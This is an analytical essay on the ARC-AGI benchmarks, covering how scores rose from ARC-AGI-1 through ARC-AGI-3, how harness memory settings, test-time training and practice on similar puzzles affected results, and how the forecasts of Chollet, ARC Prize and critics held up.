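In 2023, Mitchell reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4 did much worse with pictures than with text, and concluded that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained between people and AI. Her group's position is now more specific. They accept that models match or beat people on some scores, and that unhumanlike reasoning can be useful in science. But they object to treating a score as proof of the underlying ability, which is a criticism of ARC's scoring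 as much as of the models. They also think models need to grasp human abstractions if they are to generalise and explain themselves in ways people understand.

There is also some evidence that models do form abstractions. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for Mitchell's 16 concepts and examined the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving, tended to produce more similar internal states than puzzles that used different ones. This held for 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and for nearly as many when the puzzles looked alike. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve puzzles. The model got at least one of ten test grids right for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

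### Memory between moves

To find out why models failed at the games, the ARC Prize Foundation examined what they wrote as they played. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), it collected 160 replays. Both models had scored below 0.5%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings. Three kinds of error stood out.

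The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that a certain key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key poured paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target pattern. The second error was to mistake a game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5, for example, thought a game about combining keys was Breakout. The third was to win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It still believed this in the second level, where it got stuck.

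ARC Prize reads these errors as failures to form and revise a theory of the game, which is what the missing-ability explanation predicts. The first error is decent evidence against a perception problem, since the models correctly identified what their actions did. But poor memory could produce much the same behaviour, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to combine its discoveries from whatever it wrote down. GPT-5.5's reasoning is weaker evidence than Opus's, because it came from a special run in which the model was asked to describe its thinking more fully.

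OpenAI tested the memory explanation in July. The official harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised the old history. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote a sixth as much. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no model had got past the first.

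This is strong evidence that the harness had limited the model's performance. OpenAI first kept the reasoning and then added the summaries. It reports that each change helped, but it published only the combined score, so we can't tell which helped more. Memory also mattered in the mazes, where removing the three previous pictures cut solves from 27 to 14.

Chollet largely accepted the point, since these were general settings that any OpenAI customer could use. According to The Decoder, he saw "a potential parity issue" in letting each company use its own settings, but was willing to allow it as long as the settings and costs were clearly reported.

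In September the Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries over only what the model writes in its visible reply, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
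| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort when its reasoning was kept, but under the Standard harness it did worse with a little hidden reasoning than with none. This is probably because a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking moves into the hidden reasoning, which the harness deletes, and the model makes up for the loss only at higher effort. GPT-6.2's scores of 100% and 70.3% show a similar gap.

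ARC Prize now reports results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It defends the Standard harness as the same simple test for every company's models. It is reasonable to expect a general system to manage with notes, but the human testers didn't have to, since they kept their thoughts from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter is the better test of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because the Standard harness also tests how well the model selects what to write down.

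Memory can't explain all of the improvement, however, and something about the model must also have improved a great deal. Under the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra later scored 62.7%. Astra also did better on the harder semi-private games with only its notes than Sol did on the easier public games with its full memory.

### Small networks and the number of examples

Language models may also fail because they are built to write an answer from left to right, one piece at a time, which doesn't suit every puzzle. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to extend small grids with their mirror image. It solved 28% when the original came first, but only 13% when it had to write the reflection first.

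Some researchers have therefore tried very different designs. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), are small networks that process a puzzle repeatedly instead of writing out a chain of thought. TRM has about 7 million parameters, the numbers a network learns, while language models have billions. TRM reads the grid cell by cell and passes it through the same two layers again and again until a learned signal stops it. It also learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, which is supposed to encode the puzzle's rule. Training adjusts these numbers and the network together until the outputs match the puzzle's examples. For a test grid, the network uses the numbers it learned for that puzzle.

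Mondorf and colleagues trained TRM and VARC on their 1,600 new puzzles, with three examples per puzzle. VARC is the 18-million-parameter image model from the paper that calls ARC a vision problem. TRM got 7.4% of the test grids right and VARC 17.6%, whereas Qwen3.5-27B, which saw the three examples only in its prompt, got 63.5%. The small models could score higher, because the researchers left out test-time training and allowed only one guess. But neither TRM's recursive design nor VARC's visual one was enough to learn most rules from three examples.

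The researchers then gave VARC 24 examples of each puzzle instead of three. Its score on the same test grids rose to 77.4%, higher than any language model they tested, and the share of puzzles on which it got all ten grids right rose from 2% to 58.3%. A tiny network with no language or general knowledge can evidently learn most of these rules if it gets eight times as many examples. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, since the network lacks efficiency. It also fits the critics' view that a high score may reflect little more than practice.

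Training a model on the parts of a puzzle may not help it solve whole puzzles, though. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3, a small language model, on thousands of puzzles that each used a single operation. Its score on one operation, building a large grid from copies of a small one, rose from 1% to 78%, but its score on ordinary ARC tasks, which combine such operations, fell from 5% to 2%.

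## What closed the gaps, and how each side read it

Researchers in these experiments mostly kept the model fixed and changed one condition. The labs and competitors who raised the headline scores usually changed several things at once, though most steps introduced something identifiably new.

### ARC-AGI-1: more attempts, retraining and o3

In mid-2024, GPT-4o alone solved 5% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, got much better results from the same model by having it write many short Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. His code ran the programs on the demonstration pairs and used ones that reproduced the pairs to answer the test. With around 8,000 programs per puzzle, according to a summary quoted in *State of the art*, the method solved 50% of the public test tasks.

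GPT-4o had probably seen the public tasks in training, so that score was open to doubt, though Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had at least measured it on tasks not used to tune the method. ARC Prize provided a better check by running the method on its new semi-private set, where it scored 43%, compared with 42% on the full public evaluation set. Another leading entry, MARA(BARC) + MIT (ARC Prize, 2024), scored 62.8% on public tasks but 47.5% on semi-private ones. Some of that drop may reflect harder tasks, since ARC Prize suspects the sets differ in difficulty.

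ARC Prize compared Greenblatt's method with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. In both cases, each doubling of computing power raised accuracy by about the same number of points. This fit the views of people who expected more compute to solve the problem, and also those of Chollet, who had long recommended using a neural network to guide a search through possible programs. Critics added that Greenblatt had supplied much of the intelligence by designing the prompts and choosing how the grids were written out.

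Each of these readings has some merit. GPT-4o could evidently produce the right program for many puzzles, but so rarely that something else had to find it among thousands of wrong ones. Chollet's formula doesn't penalize this search, because it leaves out computing power.

Competitors in ARC Prize 2024 had far less compute and could not use GPT-4o, but their best score on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5%. Much of the progress came from test-time training. A typical system makes variants of a puzzle's demonstration pairs by rotating the grids or swapping colours, then hides one output at a time to create practice questions. It updates the model's weights on these questions before answering the real test. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, in *Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective* (2025), report 71.6% on the public evaluation tasks with an open model, above the average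 person's 60.2%.

Test-time training fits the missing-ability explanation's prediction, because the model learns from the new task instead of relying on fixed weights. But these systems were usually trained on many ARC-like puzzles first. An exception is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a co-author. According to ARC Prize (2025), this network of 76,000 parameters starts from random values and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes to find the shortest description of it. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Training on other puzzles can't explain that score, though the designers did build assumptions about grids and colours into the network.

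In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to come close to solving the whole set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two levels of compute on 100 semi-private tasks. With 6 attempts per task, o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 a task. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a task. The second run used 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of compute.

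Chollet, who six months earlier had doubted that models would reach human scores soon, called the result a genuine breakthrough. Going from GPT-3 to GPT-4o had taken four years and raised the score only from 0% to 5%, so he concluded that making models bigger would not alone have produced o3's result. He thought, though he admitted this was speculation, that o3 searched through possible chains of thought until it found one that described a solution, and that this let it build new programs, which earlier models could not do.

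The argument against simply enlarging GPT-4o is strong, but it is much weaker against scaling more broadly, because o3 was still a language model, with additional training and far more computing time per answer. Someone who had backed scaling could fairly say that labs were able to train the missing ability into their existing systems.

OpenAI had also trained o3 on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set. The test tasks were different, and the training set exists for this purpose, so the forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* was wrong to describe this as training on the test. OpenAI staff said that the ARC tasks were a tiny part of the training data. But ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much they had helped.

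Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, was unconvinced. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, written the day after the announcement, he saw no sign that OpenAI had solved a "decades-old core problem", by which he means that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the kind of data they were trained on. He also objected, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, that no outside scientists had examined the system. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored only 41% at its low setting, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Marcus (2025) took the failure to replicate as a reason to distrust the original result.

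Marcus was right that the demonstrated system was never released to the public. But his objection did not hold up as a judgment of what such models could do. In June 2026, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% on the same benchmark.

### ARC-AGI-2 and practice on similar puzzles

The released o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself at $0.81 a task, and 54% at about $30 a task inside a system by the start-up Poetiq that had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. ARC Prize expected labs to build this kind of checking into their own products. Such changes may or may not explain why GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

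By then labs were using ARC scores to market their models. OpenAI had announced the o3 result in a broadcast with ARC Prize's president, and in 2025 OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported ARC scores in the documents that accompany new models. A lab that advertises a score has a reason to train for it. The Decoder made this criticism in the title of its 2025 article, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

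ARC Prize believes that models have overfitted to both grid sets through practice on similar public puzzles. As evidence, it cites that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code unprompted, but it can't tell how much the practice helped. Mitchell's group found that GPT-5.2 did worse when symbols replaced the digits, which is also evidence of practice, though less direct.

Private test sets offer only partial protection, preventing a model from memorising the answers as long as the tasks stay secret. The semi-private tasks are less secure because ARC Prize has to send them to the labs' servers to test commercial models. Even with a fully private set, the scores can reveal a little about the tasks. By 2024, competitors had submitted about 10,000 entries against the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and they could keep any changes that happened to raise their scores. Most importantly, a private set can't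 stop anyone from practising on thousands of puzzles of the same kind.

The yearly competition does more to remove the first two worries than the third. Its entries run offline, so nobody can send the tasks to a lab. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, when Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, took first place. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% target. Leaked answers are a poor explanation for a rise that large, but practice is still a good one. The 2025 winner, NVARC, openly relied on synthetic puzzles, along with test-time training.

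If practice on grids had given models a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, good grid solvers should also have done fairly well on the games in ARC-AGI-3, but many did not. In ARC Prize's results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, 81.7% and 83.9%, but Inkling scored 2.55% on the games and Sonnet scored 72.44%. Meta's Muse Spark Open solved 57.5% of ARC-AGI-2, about as much as an average person, but scored 0.42% on the games.

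The training-coverage explanation predicts this result, which suggests that a high score on the grids is weak evidence of the ability Chollet had in mind. The result isn't conclusive, because the games also require exploration and memory, and differences in the test setup may account for part of the gap between models.

### ARC-AGI-3: from below 1% to 100%

The rise in scores on the games took less than eight months. In that time, ARC Prize changed the human baseline and began reporting results under a second test condition, the Provider Adapter, which keeps a model's hidden reasoning. The highest listed scores are therefore not all comparable.

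| Date (2026) | Model | Highest listed score | Standard harness, where reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | below 1% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | 70.3% |

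EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra highlighted the higher of its two scores. But on the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from below 1% in March to 81.2% in November, so the change in conditions explains only part of the rise.

With its reasoning kept, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize admits that before launch it thought a model might finish a game but would need much more trial and error than a person, so efficiency would still separate humans from AI. It found instead that once frontier models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people do.

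By ARC-AGI-3's measure, Astra learns these games at least as efficiently as people. The measure doesn't account for prior knowledge, and Astra had far more than core knowledge about objects and space. Adults also come to the test with years of experience, including with video games. A defender of the 2019 definition can still argue that Astra is less intelligent than its score suggests, but that argument now depends on Astra's training.

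### Are the notes a symbolic system?

As it played, Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand. In one game it recorded the direction a part faced and the lengths of several coloured bars, then listed its next moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic models of the game, and found them more precise than other AI systems' notes.

Such notes fit a view that Marcus has defended for decades, that neural networks need the explicit rules and variables of symbolic AI to reason reliably. After the o3 announcement, he endorsed a call for "systems capable of true logical reasoning". The best evidence for the view on ARC-AGI-3 comes from Schema, a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens and plan with it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with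 Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its weights unchanged, scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, against 13.33% in the official setup and 38.3% in OpenAI's own.

When a game scored below 80, Schema replayed it with more reasoning and kept the better result. Human testers had no such second chance, but it is hard to attribute a rise of 82 points to replays. Sol apparently had most of the abilities the games required, but did not combine them into a working method until the harness imposed one. This is evidence against the idea that Sol lacked the components of fluid intelligence, though it may still have lacked the ability to combine them.

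In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) present a system with no neural network. It tries small programs and prefers those that describe a puzzle most briefly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with NVARC's neural system, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, higher than NVARC's winning score the year before. Case and Danger conclude that a combination works better than either part, and they don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

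The reply is that nobody had to build the symbols into Astra, because a neural network learned to write them, much as a person learns algebra. Tufa Labs, which won ARC-AGI-3's first milestone prize in June 2026, had a small open model write and run Python as it played. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools made the model worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to showing the board as a picture as well as text. ARC Prize also notes that the third-placed entry did best with its extra components switched off.

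Much of this disagreement is about what "neurosymbolic" means. The games support the neurosymbolic view well if the view is that a system works better when it writes down explicit rules and checks them. But if the view is that engineers must add a separate reasoning component because networks can't learn to do this, Astra is a clear counterexample, at least for games of this size.

### How the forecasts turned out

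Chollet and ARC Prize have been good at predicting that current models would fail the next test, but much worse at predicting how long they would keep failing. In December 2024, Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of compute. The released version of o3 scored about 3%, though it was not the same system the prediction was about. Chollet also expected a smart person to score over 95% without training, much higher than the average tester scored.

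In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that reaching the target accuracy on the grid puzzles was now mainly a matter of engineering, while doing it efficiently still needed "science and ideas". The first claim held up well. A year later, Chen's entry passed the target within the competition's limits on computing power, so either somebody had found the ideas or the problem needed fewer of them than ARC Prize thought. ARC Prize also expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas, and labs nearly saturated it in just over five months.

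Each test has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, until o3. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about fifteen months, from its release to Claude Fable 5's 89.2%. ARC Prize has succeeded at predicting failure partly because it designs each new test around what current models do badly. A low score at launch is therefore weaker evidence of a deep deficit than it would be on a test written without looking at the models.

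### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving target

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will measure an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. ARC Prize accepts that AI can now work through open problems once somebody has formalised them, and cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It argues that ARC-AGI-3 was still a narrow test because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real problems often have neither.

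To a critic, this looks like a theory that no result can refute. When models failed the grids, the missing ingredient was fluid intelligence. When they passed, it became the ability to explore and set goals, and now that they have passed the games, it is invention. ARC Prize answers that it changes the tests openly, because it aims to keep finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI until none are left. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when creating such tasks "becomes simply impossible".

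That condition could be met. If designers tried hard for several years and every task that ordinary people found easy was also easy for models, Chollet would have to concede. But the condition applies to the whole programme, and particular diagnoses made along the way can be wrong even if it is never met. The claim that efficiency would keep separating humans from AI on the games was specific enough to test, and it failed.

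The condition that tasks be easy for humans may also be harder to meet with ARC-AGI-4. Most people can work out a small game in a few minutes, but it is much less obvious that most can produce a new idea on demand. If the tasks are hard for ordinary people as well, a low AI score would no longer be evidence of something that people have and models lack.
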